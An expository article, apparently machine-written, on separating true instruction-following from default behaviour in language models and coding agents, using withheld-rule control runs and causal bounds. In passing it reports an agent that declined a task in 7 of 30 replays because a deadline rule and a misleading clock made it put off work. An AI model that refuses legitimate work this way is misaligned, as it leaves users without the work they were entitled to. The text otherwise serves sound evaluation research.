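# Telling whether a model followed an instruction or would have acted that way anyway

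## Why a passed check may not show that a rule was followed

Developers steer language models with written rules, such as "reply in French", "run the tests before committing" or "leave the configuration files alone". Instruction-following evaluation measures how often a model satisfies rules like these. Developers use the scores to choose between models and to judge how much they can rely on a rule.

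*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, notes that an agent obeying a rule "may simply have been going to do that anyway". A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own until it finishes a programming task. Suppose an evaluator asks one to fix a bug in a small web service without writing an extra documentation file. The agent changes two lines and writes no documentation, so a checker finds no new file and records a pass. But if this agent never writes documentation after a two-line fix, the folder would have looked the same without the rule. The evaluator has then learned something about the agent's habits but nothing about the rule's effect.

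### How rule-level scoring works

A rule here is one requirement given to a model that is specific enough to judge a run as passing or failing it, such as "use at most 150 words" but not "write well." *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced IFEval, the standard example of scoring rule by rule. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report that applies IFEval, describes it as about 500 prompts with one to three rules each, drawn from 25 types. A rule might require a keyword to appear a certain number of times, set a length limit, or require the answer to be in JSON.

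The model gets a prompt containing the rule and writes a response. A program called the checker then marks the response as pass or fail. The pass rate is the share of these verdicts that are passes. IFEval computes it both per rule and per prompt, and a prompt passes only if the response satisfies every rule in it.

Harness-IF applies the same scheme to long coding sessions. It has 60 items, each made up of one task with its files, user turns and 25 to 35 rules. Many rules can't be checked by a program, so a judge (a language model that decides whether a response satisfies a rule) takes part in about 87% of the verdicts. A rule that never had an occasion to apply is marked "not applicable" instead of pass or fail. Huang and colleagues drop those verdicts and keep the clean passes and fails, which leaves 37,616 eligible verdicts from 12 models that each attempted every item three times.

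Dropping the inapplicable rules does not help with the documentation file, though, because the agent could have written one. Prohibitions nearly always apply, and a model will pass the check for each one that forbids something it would not have done anyway.

The checker receives the rule and the response, but not the response the same model would have written to the same prompt without the rule, because nobody has produced it. Even a perfectly accurate checker would therefore pass both an agent that avoided a forbidden action because of the rule and an agent that would have avoided it anyway. Huang and colleagues compare their benchmark with ten earlier ones, and the five that fully score rule by rule, including IFEval, have no control for what models do without the rule.

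How much this distorts a score depends on the rules. IFEval's are arbitrary enough that few responses satisfy them by accident. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on adjusting how strongly a model follows an instruction, tested six open models of 1.2 to 14 billion parameters on IFEval with the instructions removed. Between 8.5% and 10.0% of prompts still passed, compared with 53% to 83% with the instructions in place. The rate for single rules is probably higher, since a prompt with three rules counts only if all three pass. So most of each model's IFEval score comes from the instructions.

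An evaluator can eliminate accidental passes by choosing a strange enough rule. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, told the coding agent Claude Code to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`. The comment never appeared in 1,669 functions that the agent wrote without the rule, so a pass can be attributed to the rule.

People mostly ask coding models for things like tests, tidy commits and short summaries, which are roughly what developers already train the models to produce. Huang and colleagues started their library of 642 rules from a survey of instruction files in public software projects. They labelled 115 of the rules default-matching, meaning that the rules ask for what models already tend to do. The more sensible a rule is, the more likely it seems that a good model would satisfy it unprompted, so a pass is weaker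 evidence that the model was following the rule.

### Compliance as dependence on the rule

To tell the explanations apart, we need to distinguish default behaviour from compliance. Default behaviour is what a model does on a particular task, in a particular context, when the rule is absent. From here on, we say that a model complies on a task when it passes the check with the rule in place and would have failed without it.

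In everyday usage, a model complies with a rule whenever its behavior matches the rule, whether or not the rule caused the behavior. A driver who never goes above 40 complies with a limit of 50 in this sense. This wider sense seems to be enough for a user who wanted no documentation file and got none, since that user has no reason to care why. If the tasks, rules and model all stay as they were in the test, the plain pass rate is the right measure. Crediting the rule with the result, or predicting what happens when something changes, requires the narrower sense, in which the rule must have caused the behavior.

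Dependence requires only that the text of the rule changed what the model did, in whatever way. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the instruction files that coding agents load for particular jobs. One rule they tested tells the agent to read a certain index file before saving a note, and the check looks for the file's path in the answer. Sixteen models gave five answers each. None of the 80 answers passed without the rule, and 43 passed with it. The answers clearly depended on the rule, but no model could have guessed the path, so part of the effect comes from giving the models information they lacked. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their check also credits an answer that merely repeats a string the model was shown.

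### The four ways a run can respond

Any run on a task has two possible outcomes with the rule and two without it, which makes four combinations.

| Response type | Rule given | Rule withheld | In the documentation case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes either way | pass | pass | The agent had no inclination to write the file |
| Passes only with the rule | pass | fail | The rule stopped a file that the agent would have written |
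| Fails either way | fail | fail | The agent writes the file regardless |
| Passes only without the rule | fail | pass | The agent writes the file only when the rule brings up the subject |

Only "passes only with the rule" is compliance in the sense above. Something close to "passes only without the rule" also occurs. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) gave language models a case and a regulatory rule, asked whether the case complied, and then asked again with the rule deleted. Two of the five models were slightly more accurate without the rule, so deleting it must have corrected more of their verdicts than it spoiled.

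A single run shows what the agent did with the rule or without it, but not both. If the agent was given the rule and passed, the run could be "passes either way" or "passes only with the rule", and the transcript can't settle which. If it failed, it might have failed anyway, or the rule might have caused the failure. More runs with the rule in place don't resolve this. Suppose 80 out of 100 runs pass. Without the rule, all 80 might still have passed, or none of them, and the rule may have caused all 20 failures. A score of 80% is therefore consistent with a rule effect, which is the pass rate with the rule minus the pass rate without it, anywhere from plus 80 to minus 20 percentage points.

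Statisticians know this problem from medicine, where a patient either takes the drug or does not, and nobody observes the other outcome. A language model can start the same task again with no memory of the previous attempt, but the two runs may still differ by chance. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, and a long task gives them more chances to diverge. In Harness-IF, a model's pass rate on a single item differed by an average of 15.6 points between the best and worst of three rounds run under the same conditions. A pass with the rule and a fail without it may therefore be luck, and one pair of runs cannot show whether the rule made the difference in either. Repeated runs can estimate the rule's average effect, which is the share of runs that pass only with the rule minus the share that pass only without it. But this average can hide effects that cancel out, since a rule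 that helps in a tenth of runs and backfires in another tenth has an average effect of zero.

### A rule that made no difference may not be a rule that the model ignored

Defining compliance as dependence makes a null result easy to misread. Suppose the evaluator repeats the bug fix many times without the rule, and the agent never writes documentation. The rule made no difference for this model on this task, but that doesn't mean the agent disregards such rules. It may be thoroughly disposed to obey them and have had no chance to show it, like the driver at 40 who would have slowed down for a lower limit.

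If we measure only how often deleting a rule changes a model's verdicts, it is hard to tell a model that judges easy cases well from one that gives nearly every case the same answer. The regulatory experiment of Sadhu and colleagues included both. Deleting the rule changed the verdicts of their four general-purpose models in only 5% to 8% of cases. Those models were right 90% to 92% of the time with the rule and stayed within four points of that without it, so the case description was apparently enough for most verdicts. The fifth model, Llama Guard, is a content-safety classifier that the team had adapted to take custom rules. Its verdicts changed in only 1.4% of cases, but it answered "compliant" 98.5% of the time regardless of the input, and it was right about half the time.

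Sadhu and colleagues warn against treating an unchanged verdict as proof that a model ignored the rule, and they attribute the low figures more to easy cases than to general neglect. That seems right for deletion, but it fits less well with another of their tests, in which they reversed the rule's obligations by turning "must" into "must not". The general-purpose models still changed their verdicts in only 6% to 14% of cases. Some of those verdicts may have been legally correct under the reversed rule too, but a model that was reading the rule would probably have changed its verdict more often.

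A failed check doesn't prove that a model ignored the rule either, because the model may have understood the rule but lacked the skill to carry it out. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on computer tasks and simulated robot tasks under unusual rules, and asked each agent a multiple-choice question about the rule before it acted. On the robot tasks, GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of these questions correctly but succeeded in about 20% of the runs. In one failed run, it knew the order in which to load four coloured blocks into a box but gave up when it couldn't get the first block to settle into its cell.

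### When the rule, the task or the model changes

A model that passes a check by default will keep passing only while its default matches the rule. Liu and colleagues also ran some of their tasks without giving the models any rule, and examined the few runs that succeeded. One task was to merge conflicting records. The workspace contained a file of timestamps, and all three models in this test kept the newer value of each field, which happened to be what the unseen rule required. If the rule changed to require the older values, a model relying on this habit would start failing, even though the model itself hadn't changed.

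Liu and colleagues tested for such habits by writing three conflicting versions of the rule for every task, so that a fixed habit could satisfy at most one. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 76% of 37 computer tasks under one version and on 49% under each of the others, but on only 38% under all three. Habit explains little of the 76%, because the model succeeded on just 5% of these tasks when given no rule. Some drop to the 38% is also expected, because three successes are harder to get than one. Still, models seem to do better on some tasks when the rule matches their habits. In the puzzle game 2048, they did far better with rules that matched the game's usual aims, such as a high score, than with a rule to keep the largest tile in a corner.

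A model's default behavior can also change with the task while the rule stays the same. In a reversal of the opening example, Huang and colleagues describe two agents that wrote an extra documentation file, although a rule explicitly forbade it, on a task that naturally invited explanation. A team that had tested the rule only on two-line fixes would have recorded a perfect score and had no warning of this failure.

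A high compliance score may also reflect what a model would have done anyway. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) tested whether six models follow instructions about how to do a job. When told to, the models recorded a rationale for each decision in 97% of sessions, but they masked personal data before analysing it in only 4% and never opened files one at a time. Shin attributes this to training that rewards detailed, helpful answers but not following a procedure. If so, much of the 97% may come from a tendency to explain decisions rather than from the instruction. Without matching sessions for comparison, we can't tell how often the models would record a rationale if nobody asked for one, or if they were told to leave it out.

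*ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of formatting rules, points out that a ban on bullet points requires a change only from a model that would otherwise have used a list. That model and one that would have written prose anyway can both score 100% on the ban, so a developer who switches from one to the other cannot tell from the score which of their other rules will oppose the new model's defaults. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct for this, because the effect varies between models. When Huang and colleagues counted only the rules they had labelled as opposing defaults, all 12 of their models scored lower, but the drop ranged from 3.6 to 7.4 points.

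## Running the same task with the rule withheld

To find out what a model would have done without a rule, an evaluator can run the same task again and leave the rule out. This withheld-rule re-run compares two groups of runs, called arms. The model gets the rule in the treated arm but not in the control arm, and the same checker scores both. If the rule is the only difference between the arms, any gap in their pass rates comes from the rule or from chance.

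The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the model build, the task and its files, the tools, the sampling settings and the version of the harness, which is the program that assembles the model's prompt and runs its tools.
2. Remove one rule from everything the model can read, and change nothing else.
3. Leave the checker as it was, so that it scores the control arm against a rule the model never saw.
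4. Run each arm several times, with a fresh copy of the task for every run.
5. Score the runs without knowing which arm each one came from.

Huang and colleagues re-ran tasks this way on nine models to help label the rules in Harness-IF. Nearly all the difficulty is in making the rule the only difference between the runs.

### Keeping everything else the same

Naming a model in a command does not prove that the named model answered. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested coding agents with a one-page rules file, with a neutral file and with no file. The plan named a model for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, but the command omitted it, so the tool used its default. The session logs show the same model in every request, so the three conditions are still comparable, but the results describe a different model from the planned one. For another agent, no log recorded which model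 answered.

Harnesses also change often. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) captured the first request that 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to their models. The instructions or tool definitions changed in 29% of the steps from one release to the next. One release of Claude Code replaced 18 tool definitions with a single search tool, and the next release restored them a day later. If an agent updates itself between the two arms, the evaluator may measure the effect of the update. McMillan prevented this by installing fixed versions in isolation, and recorded a fingerprint of the configuration files for every run.

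The comparison also has to account for random variation. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) gave every condition the same tasks, sampling settings and list of seeds (the numbers that start the random generator). They also alternated between conditions within each task, which helps to stop a slow change in the computing environment from affecting only one arm. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends matching runs in this way and analysing them as pairs. But two runs with the same seed can still differ for reasons other than the rule. Nabi and colleagues say that even their seeded runs were not exactly reproducible, so each arm still needs repeats.

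The date on which a task is rerun can affect the result. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Aliabadi (2026) replayed five past failures of coding agents, with and without the fixes that followed them. The replays restored the old files, but the agent read the current date from the computer's clock, so old deadlines in the files looked imminent. The agent had another rule to put off non-essential work near a deadline, and it declined the task in 7 of 30 runs on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

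Aliabadi ran each arm three times. In three of the four tasks that the agent finished, the old failure never appeared in either arm. That is weak evidence that the fixes were unnecessary, as Aliabadi acknowledges, because a failure that happens in half of all runs will be absent from all three runs one time in eight.

### Withholding one rule or all of them

To say that a particular rule works, an evaluator has to withhold that rule alone, which measures what it adds to the rest. Withholding all the rules at once measures their combined effect. A task with 30 rules would need 30 control arms to test each one. Running a single control arm with no rules is much less work, because the checker can score its outputs against all 30. It seems reasonable to start there and then withhold the most important rules one at a time.

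Removing several rules at once can mislead the evaluator because rules can overlap. A request for minimal changes may already stop an agent from writing a documentation file. The pass rate for "write no documentation" would then fall when the evaluator removes both rules, even if removing the documentation rule alone would change nothing.

Dhuri's results show that it can be hard to trace an effect to one line of a rules file. Codex CLI passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without the file and 67.7% with it. One line of the file required a key on any request that a sender might repeat, so that the request would take effect only once. The agent's messages mentioned this requirement in all six repositories where its score fell, and the hidden tests never sent such a key. But another line required the strictest reading of anything ambiguous, which may be why the agent applied the key requirement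 so widely. Dhuri did not withhold either line alone, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Measuring only a broad outcome can also hide the effect of a single rule. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared ways of giving agents a project's context file over 288 runs and found no measurable difference in whether the code was correct. But in the one repository whose file included a warning that tests were costly, the agents less often ran the full test suite blindly. Evaluators therefore need to check for the specific behaviour each rule requires.

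### Deleting the rule or replacing it with neutral text

Deleting the rule from the prompt is the most direct way to measure a model's default behaviour. But it also shortens the prompt, and an extra sentence can change what a model does regardless of its content.

Nabi and colleagues found such an effect in program repair. They limited how many tokens, or fragments of text, an agent could use, and ran each condition 544 times over 136 tasks. When they enforced the limit without mentioning it, the agent repaired the program in 53.5% of runs. Adding a sentence that stated the limit raised this to 57.9%, but a sentence of similar length that didn't mention the limit raised it to 60.7%, which is 7.2 points above the rate with no added sentence (95% interval 4.0 to 10.5). The information about the limit therefore seems to have contributed nothing to the 4.4-point gain over leaving the sentence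 out.

The neutral sentence said that the task was one of a batch of automated program-repair evaluations. Nabi and colleagues think any added sentence might have had the same effect, but they tested only one wording and can't rule out that the mention of an evaluation mattered. Testing several neutral sentences on different subjects would help settle this.

*VibeMemBench* (2026) reports a similar result for deletion. The experiment removed lines flagged as instructions from the records of earlier work that coding agents receive as memory. On average, the agents then succeeded in 0.60 more of the four runs per case. Removing the same number of unflagged lines at random produced a gain of 0.48, so most of the improvement apparently came from having less text.

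Both experiments measured success at the task rather than compliance with a rule, and their effects are small compared with a rule that raises a pass rate from nearly zero to over half. McMillan also varied the length of the configuration file from 25 to 500 lines. Compliance with the comment rule stayed between 60% and 68%, and length had no detectable effect. Deleting the rule is probably enough when the expected effect is large and the behaviour is specific. If the effect is only a few points, the evaluator needs neutral text as well.

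Neutral text also has a problem, because different inputs that leave out the task can produce different default behavior. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested six models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Five of them had success rates of 92% to 96% on the designated task with the instruction and 2.5% to 9% without one, so the instruction determined which task they carried out. The sixth, SmolVLA, moved to the stove in 99% of episodes when the instruction was empty, but touched nothing in most episodes when the instruction was "do something".

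When the budget allows, it is best to run one control arm with the rule deleted and another with neutral text. If they agree, the length of the prompt is unlikely to explain the result. Dhuri's neutral file had 280 words, compared with 278 in the rules file, and contained no checkable rules. Codex CLI passed every hidden test with the neutral file, so its drop to 67.7% with the rules file came from what the rules said. A negated rule would not have served this purpose, because it gives the model a new instruction.

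### Finding other copies of the rule

After an evaluator deletes a rule from a project's instruction file, the model may still receive it from somewhere else. In the latest Claude Code release that Paixão and colleagues captured, the system prompt made up 13% of the request and tool definitions made up 77%. In 492 of the 493 releases they captured, the description of the command-line tool included an instruction to credit Claude as co-author in commit messages. If a project file contained the same rule, deleting it there would probably change nothing, and the evaluator might conclude that the model credits itself by default.

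Whether to delete the harness's copy too depends on the question. A developer deciding whether the project file needs the line should keep the harness's instructions unchanged, since they will be present in normal use. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model would credit itself without being told has to remove both copies.

To find copies of the rule, an evaluator can redirect the agent's requests to a local server that saves them, as Paixão and colleagues did. The search should cover paraphrases as well as exact wording, and it should include later requests because some instructions load only during the task. One of Aliabadi's replays had a leftover copy. It tested an automatic check that rejected long dashes in letters, but a written ban on the dashes remained in both arms. The replay could therefore provide evidence about the automatic check, but not about whether the agent still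 needed the written ban.

### Existing code and the default

Existing code can steer a model almost as strongly as a written rule. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to add an endpoint (an address where a web service answers requests) to a small service. The agents could write it in either of two ways and pass the hidden tests, for example by returning a record's ID as a number or as a string.

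Zhu and colleagues tested how guidance affected two agents on two choices, the format of IDs and whether to wrap each response in an outer "data" field. For each choice, they made one option the target and wrote all six existing endpoints with the other. They then gave the agents no guidance, a written rule, a code example of the target, or both the rule and the example. The table shows how many runs out of 15 passed the hidden tests and used the target.

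| Agent and choice | No guidance | Written rule | Code example | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ID format | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| gpt-6-sol, ID format | 0 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrapper | 0 | 15 | 8 | 15 |
| gpt-6-sol, wrapper | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total out of 60 | 0 | 59 | 38 | 60 |

No run used the target without guidance, so coincidence can't explain the 59 successes with the written rule. Of the 38 successes with code examples, 30 came from gpt-6-sol, which followed the example in every run, and only 8 came from Sonnet. The written rule may have had more successes because it included a statement that it took precedence over the existing code, which the example lacked, so these totals don't show that agents follow prose better than code.

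The result also held outside the purpose-built service. In four open-source projects, none of the 120 runs without guidance used the wrapper. When the project's instruction file asked for the wrapper, 117 runs used it and passed the tests.

In another part of the study, Zhu and colleagues removed all six endpoints to see what agents do with no example to copy. Four agents each made six kinds of choice 15 times, and in 359 of the 360 runs they chose the same default for each kind. When all six endpoints were present and used the opposite approach, the agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs. For instance, they used a lookup table to turn priority codes into labels in 59 of 60 runs without examples, but in none of 60 runs when the existing code used a chain of if-statements.

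A rule to use a lookup table would therefore match the same models' default in one repository and oppose it in the other. Because a model's default depends on context, an evaluator can't measure it once and assume it holds in every project. Not all of the reversal comes from the code, because when endpoints were present, the task description also told the agents to follow existing conventions. Zhu and colleagues also collected the two sets of runs under different execution settings, although that seems unlikely to explain such a complete reversal.

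The control arm must contain the same files as the treated arm, down to details that look unimportant. In one test, Sonnet adopted an alternative naming style in 11 of 15 runs when the file that lists tasks contained a single example of it. It never adopted the style when there were two examples in the other two task files.

### Checking that the model received the rule

If the rule never reaches the model in the treated arm, the evaluator has simply run the control arm twice and will find no effect. This can easily happen with coding agents. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that a rule restricted to certain file paths loads only when the agent touches a matching file. If an instruction file that loads on demand is longer than 40,000 characters, a model with a 200,000-token context window receives only its beginning and a note to read the rest. In McMillan's experiment,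 Claude Code didn't read AGENTS.md files by default, so McMillan added a line importing them into a file it did read.

The evaluator should save the model's input and search it for the text of the rule. Finding the text proves that the model received the rule, but not that the rule had any effect.

It is safer to keep every treated run, including those in which the agent never loaded the file containing the rule, and report the effect of putting the rule in that file. An agent that opens more files may also be working more carefully, so discarding the other runs could leave a more careful set of treated runs, and the evaluator can't pick out the matching runs in the control arm. To measure the effect of a rule that the model has received, the evaluator can move it to a file that always loads and run the treated arm again.

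### Passing a rule that the agent never read

In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied what happens when agents have to find the rules themselves. They asked four agents to fix 106 issues from 49 open-source projects with rules about AI-generated contributions, and to prepare the changes for submission. Some projects had a "verify" rule requiring contributors to run certain checks before submitting. A run passed if the agent ran at least one of these checks.

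In the unaided condition, the agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. This count covers every type of rule in the study but excludes cases where the rule was already in a file that loads automatically. In another condition, Yang and colleagues quoted the rule word for word in an automatically loaded file. The table gives the results for the "verify" rule.

| Model | Passed unaided | Passed with the rule quoted |
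|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 of 26 | 12 of 26 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 26 | 11 of 26 |

In total, 49 unaided runs passed. Agents opened a policy file only 12 times, so at least 37 of those runs passed without the agent opening the file. These runs are the clearest cases of coincidence and already serve as control runs, because a rule can't change a model's behaviour if its text never reaches the model.

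This reasoning holds only if the rule was absent. An unopened policy file doesn't quite guarantee that, because the project's template for describing a change may also have asked about tests, and a model may have learned a public project's policy during training. Still, Yang and colleagues attribute the differences between agents to what each one does without the policy, and the quoted condition supports this, since no agent's count changed by more than two runs.

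The lack of change means different things for different models. GPT-5.5 already passed 92% of the time and had little room to improve. GPT-5.3-Codex had plenty of room but still failed 24 of 26 runs with the rule quoted. It could run the checks, since it did so in all 27 cases where Yang and colleagues told it afterwards which clause it had broken. In their summary, they also credit quoting with improving verification, but these counts show an improvement only after direct feedback.

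The quoted rule probably loaded for three of the agents, because they improved on another rule quoted in the same way. When Yang and colleagues quoted a rule about disclosing the use of AI, Sonnet's passes rose from 11 to 23 of 30, and both GPT models improved too. DeepSeek's results did not improve for either rule, so its scores don't show whether the rules loaded, although the team had checked beforehand which files each harness loads. Other evaluators could run a similar test by giving both arms an extra rule that is known to work, such as McMillan's comment rule. If the agent ignores that rule too, the instruction file may not have loaded.

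### Scoring without knowing the arm

A scoring program applies the same test to both arms, but a person or a judge model may read an ambiguous run differently after seeing that the agent had the rule. These scorers should therefore not see the agent's prompt. They should get the text of the rule separately, in the same form for both arms, along with the files or actions to judge.

Even with the labels hidden, an agent's messages can reveal which arm they came from. Dhuri replaced the names of the agents, repositories and arms with random keys before scoring 687 messages. But 21 of the messages mentioned the rules file, and 17 of those came from the arm that had the rules. Removing such phrases before scoring helps, as does scoring the changed files and the command log instead when the rule allows it.

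### Signs of a faulty re-run

The setup recorded in the logs should be the same in both arms except for the rule. Different harness versions are a warning sign. McMillan had to run one model on a newer version of Claude Code, which also turned on a different thinking mode, so that model's results were not cleanly comparable with the others'. Scripts can also introduce differences. In three of Dhuri's security tests, a gate blocked forbidden requests in the runs with no file and with the rules file, but not in the runs with the neutral file, so the neutral file was not a fair control in those tests.

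The re-run is also faulty if the task can't be done without information in the rule, like the file path in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, which no model could guess. The evaluator can instead give the path in both runs and withhold only the demand to read the file first.

A milder version of this problem occurs when the arms produce different numbers of usable runs. With a configuration file, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote code in 82 of McMillan's 100 runs. Without one, it wrote code in 30 of 50 and asked a clarifying question in the rest. If an evaluator drops the runs without code, the two arms may be left with different mixtures of tasks. The evaluator should report the dropped runs for each arm, separately from runs where the situation the rule covers never arose.

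The checker can also make a rule appear to change behaviour by looking for something that only the rule requests. Suppose a rule says "run the tests and save the results in test-log.txt", and the checker looks for that file. An agent in the control arm may run every test and still fail, because nobody asked it to create the file. If the evaluator wants to know whether the rule makes agents run tests, the checker should look for the test command in the log. McMillan's comment rule does not have this problem, since the comment is the behaviour under study. If no control run passes a check for a sensible habit like testing, the evaluator should read some of those runs before crediting the rule.

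## Estimating how much of the pass rate is due to the rule

After a withheld-rule re-run, the evaluator has the pass rate with the rule (p1) and the pass rate without it (p0). The rule effect is p1 − p0. For example, if rule A forbids extra documentation files and an agent passes the check in 90% of runs without the rule and 96% with it, the rule effect is 6 percentage points. If rule B asks for commit messages in the past tense and the same agent passes in 10% of runs without the rule and 70% with it, the effect is 60 percentage points.

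These differences are averages. To work out how many runs passed only because of the rule, or how much of a score is due to it, the evaluator needs more arithmetic and an assumption that is easy to overlook.

### How many runs pass only because of the rule

Each pass rate combines two of the four response types:

- p1 = passes either way + passes only with the rule
- p0 = passes either way + passes only without the rule

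Subtracting p0 from p1 removes the runs that pass either way, so the rule effect is the share of runs that pass only with the rule minus the share that pass only without it. The share that pass only without the rule can't be negative, so the share that pass only with it must be at least p1 − p0, or at least zero if p1 − p0 is negative.

There is also an upper limit. Every run that passes only with the rule passes when the rule is present, so these runs can't make up more than p1. Every one of them fails when the rule is absent, so they can't make up more than 1 − p0 either. Together:

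max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ share that pass only with the rule ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)

The share of runs that pass because of the rule is between 6% and 10% for rule A and between 60% and 70% for rule B. At the top of rule A's range, all of the 10% of runs that would have failed without the rule pass with it, but another 4% that would have passed without it fail.

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived these limits by searching over every mixture of response types that fits the two rates. They showed that narrowing the limits requires more data or another assumption. Christy and Kowalski (2024), in *Counting Defiers*, trace the mathematics to George Boole in 1854. They call the four types always takers, compliers, defiers and never takers. A defier here is a run that passes only without the rule.

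Statisticians call such groups principal strata. Rubin (2006), in *Rejoinder to Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, traces the idea to his 1996 work with Angrist and Imbens on people who do not take the treatment assigned to them. In that setting, an always taker is someone who takes the treatment whether or not it is assigned to them. Christy and Kowalski apply the names to outcomes instead, as we do here.

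The limits can be wide even when the rule effect is zero. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the "verify" rule in 11 of 26 runs with the rule quoted and 11 of 26 without it. If those rates are exact, quoting the rule may have changed nothing, or it may have turned 42% of runs from fail to pass and another 42% from pass to fail. The second possibility is hard to believe, but it is consistent with the two rates.

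### When the rule effect equals the share of rescued runs

If the rule never turns a pass into a fail, exactly p1 − p0 of the runs pass only because of it. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It seems reasonable for most direct rules, although banning a subject can lead the model to mention it when it otherwise wouldn't have.

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) found many cases where a prompt had the opposite of its intended effect. Models chose between two options, first with no hint and then with a short hint favouring one of them. On questions about which group of people to save, 17.7% of the statistically significant effects went against the hint. The figure was 10.5% on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, and 0.2% on a set of everyday dilemmas.

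Most of these hints were much weaker than a rule. They backfired most often when the prompt mentioned a survey or something the user had vaguely heard, and least often when it assigned the model a role or gave examples to copy. A direct rule probably backfires less often. But the models differed greatly. When hints had a significant effect on BBQ, they moved GPT-5.2 without reasoning the wrong way 73% of the time, but almost never did so for DeepSeek V3.2. Checking the assumption on one model therefore doesn't show that it holds for another.

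Such backfires are visible only because they outnumbered the runs that moved the intended way. Otherwise the average hides them.

### The share of passes due to the rule and the share of room closed

The same 6-point effect can look small or large depending on what the evaluator divides it by. Two ratios are useful.

**The share of passes due to the rule** is (p1 − p0) / p1. It estimates the probability that a run that passed with the rule would have failed without it. This is the ratio to use for deciding how much of a score to credit to the rule.

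**The share of available room closed**, (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0), estimates the probability that a run that would have failed without the rule passes with it. It is the ratio to use for measuring how well the rule works on the runs that need it.

Both ratios are exact only if the rule never causes a run to fail that would have passed without it. Otherwise they are lower limits, because the rule must have caused additional passes to offset those failures.

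| Measure | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate without the rule (p0) | 90% | 10% |
| Pass rate with the rule (p1) | 96% | 70% |
| Rule effect | 6 points | 60 points |
| Runs that pass only with the rule | 6% to 10% | 60% to 70% |
| Share of passes due to the rule, at least | 6% | 86% |
| Share of available room closed, at least | 60% | 67% |

Without rule A, 10 out of 100 runs would fail. The rule turns 6 of those 10 into passes, or 60%, assuming it makes no other runs fail. But 96 runs pass in total, and 90 of them would have passed anyway, so only about 6% of the passes are due to the rule. Reporting only the 60% makes A look almost as important as B, while reporting only the 6% makes it look as if the agent barely responds to A.

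Tian and Pearl link both ratios to older measures. Epidemiologists use a version of the share of passes due to the rule to estimate how many cases of a disease an exposure caused. Courts have often held an exposure responsible if it more than doubles the risk. By the same reasoning, if p1 is more than twice p0, most of the passes with the rule are due to the rule. The share of room closed matches what the psychologist Patricia Cheng calls causal power, the strength of a cause when no other causes of the same outcome are present.

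The IFEval results from *DIAL* resemble rule B, since at least 81% of every model's passes were due to the instructions.

A rule's share of room closed may differ from one task to another. A's 60% describes only the tenth of runs in which the agent would have written a documentation file. On a task where the agent nearly always writes one, the runs that fail by default may be easier or harder to change. The evaluator should report p1 and p0 alongside any ratio, since readers can calculate everything else in the table from them.

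### Why small effects near the ceiling need so many runs

Before running the two arms, an evaluator should estimate how many runs it will take to detect the effect. The usual normal approximation for the number of runs per arm is:

n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p0(1 − p0)] / (p1 − p0)²

The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the effect (80% power) with a two-sided test at the 5% level. Rule A needs 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.09) / 0.0036, or about 280 runs per arm. Rule B needs 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.09) / 0.36, or about 7. Both figures assume independent runs, but several verdicts from one item are usually correlated.

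A needs so many runs because a rule can't add more than 10 points when the agent already passes 90% of the time. Extra noise is not the cause, since pass rates vary less near 100% than near 50%, and detecting a rise from 47% to 53% would take almost 1,100 runs per arm. Suppose a rule prevents 60% of failures wherever the evaluator tests it. If the default pass rate is 10%, the rule raises it to 64%, and the evaluator needs about 9 runs per arm to detect the increase, compared with 280 when the default is 90%.

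The approximation is poor for B because 7 runs per arm are so few that, on average, fewer than one control run would pass. Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probabilities directly instead of assuming a bell curve, would detect B's effect only about 44% of the time with 7 runs per arm. It needs 12 runs per arm to reach 80%. For A, the usual correction for small counts raises the requirement only from 280 to a little over 310. The approximation also fails when every run in an arm passes, because it then treats that arm's pass rate as having no uncertainty.

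Detecting an effect takes less data than estimating a ratio precisely. Even if 280 runs per arm reproduced A's rates exactly, the 95% interval for A's share of room closed would run from about 22% to 80%. With as many runs, B's interval would be about 60% to 72%.

Another option is to test the rule in a context where the model fails more often. Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026), in *HireWatch*, asked 18 models to pick 25 job interview questions from a list of 200, of which 50 were unlawful under US federal law. Without any instruction to obey the law, no model averaged more than 6.6% unlawful questions when the prompt described only the job. When Nghiem and colleagues added a memo about an insurer's demands, the figure for GPT-4o-mini reached 41.7%. An instruction to obey the law can therefore remove at most 6.6 points in the ordinary context but up to 41.7 points under this pressure. (These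 are shares of questions rather than of runs, but the limit works the same way.)

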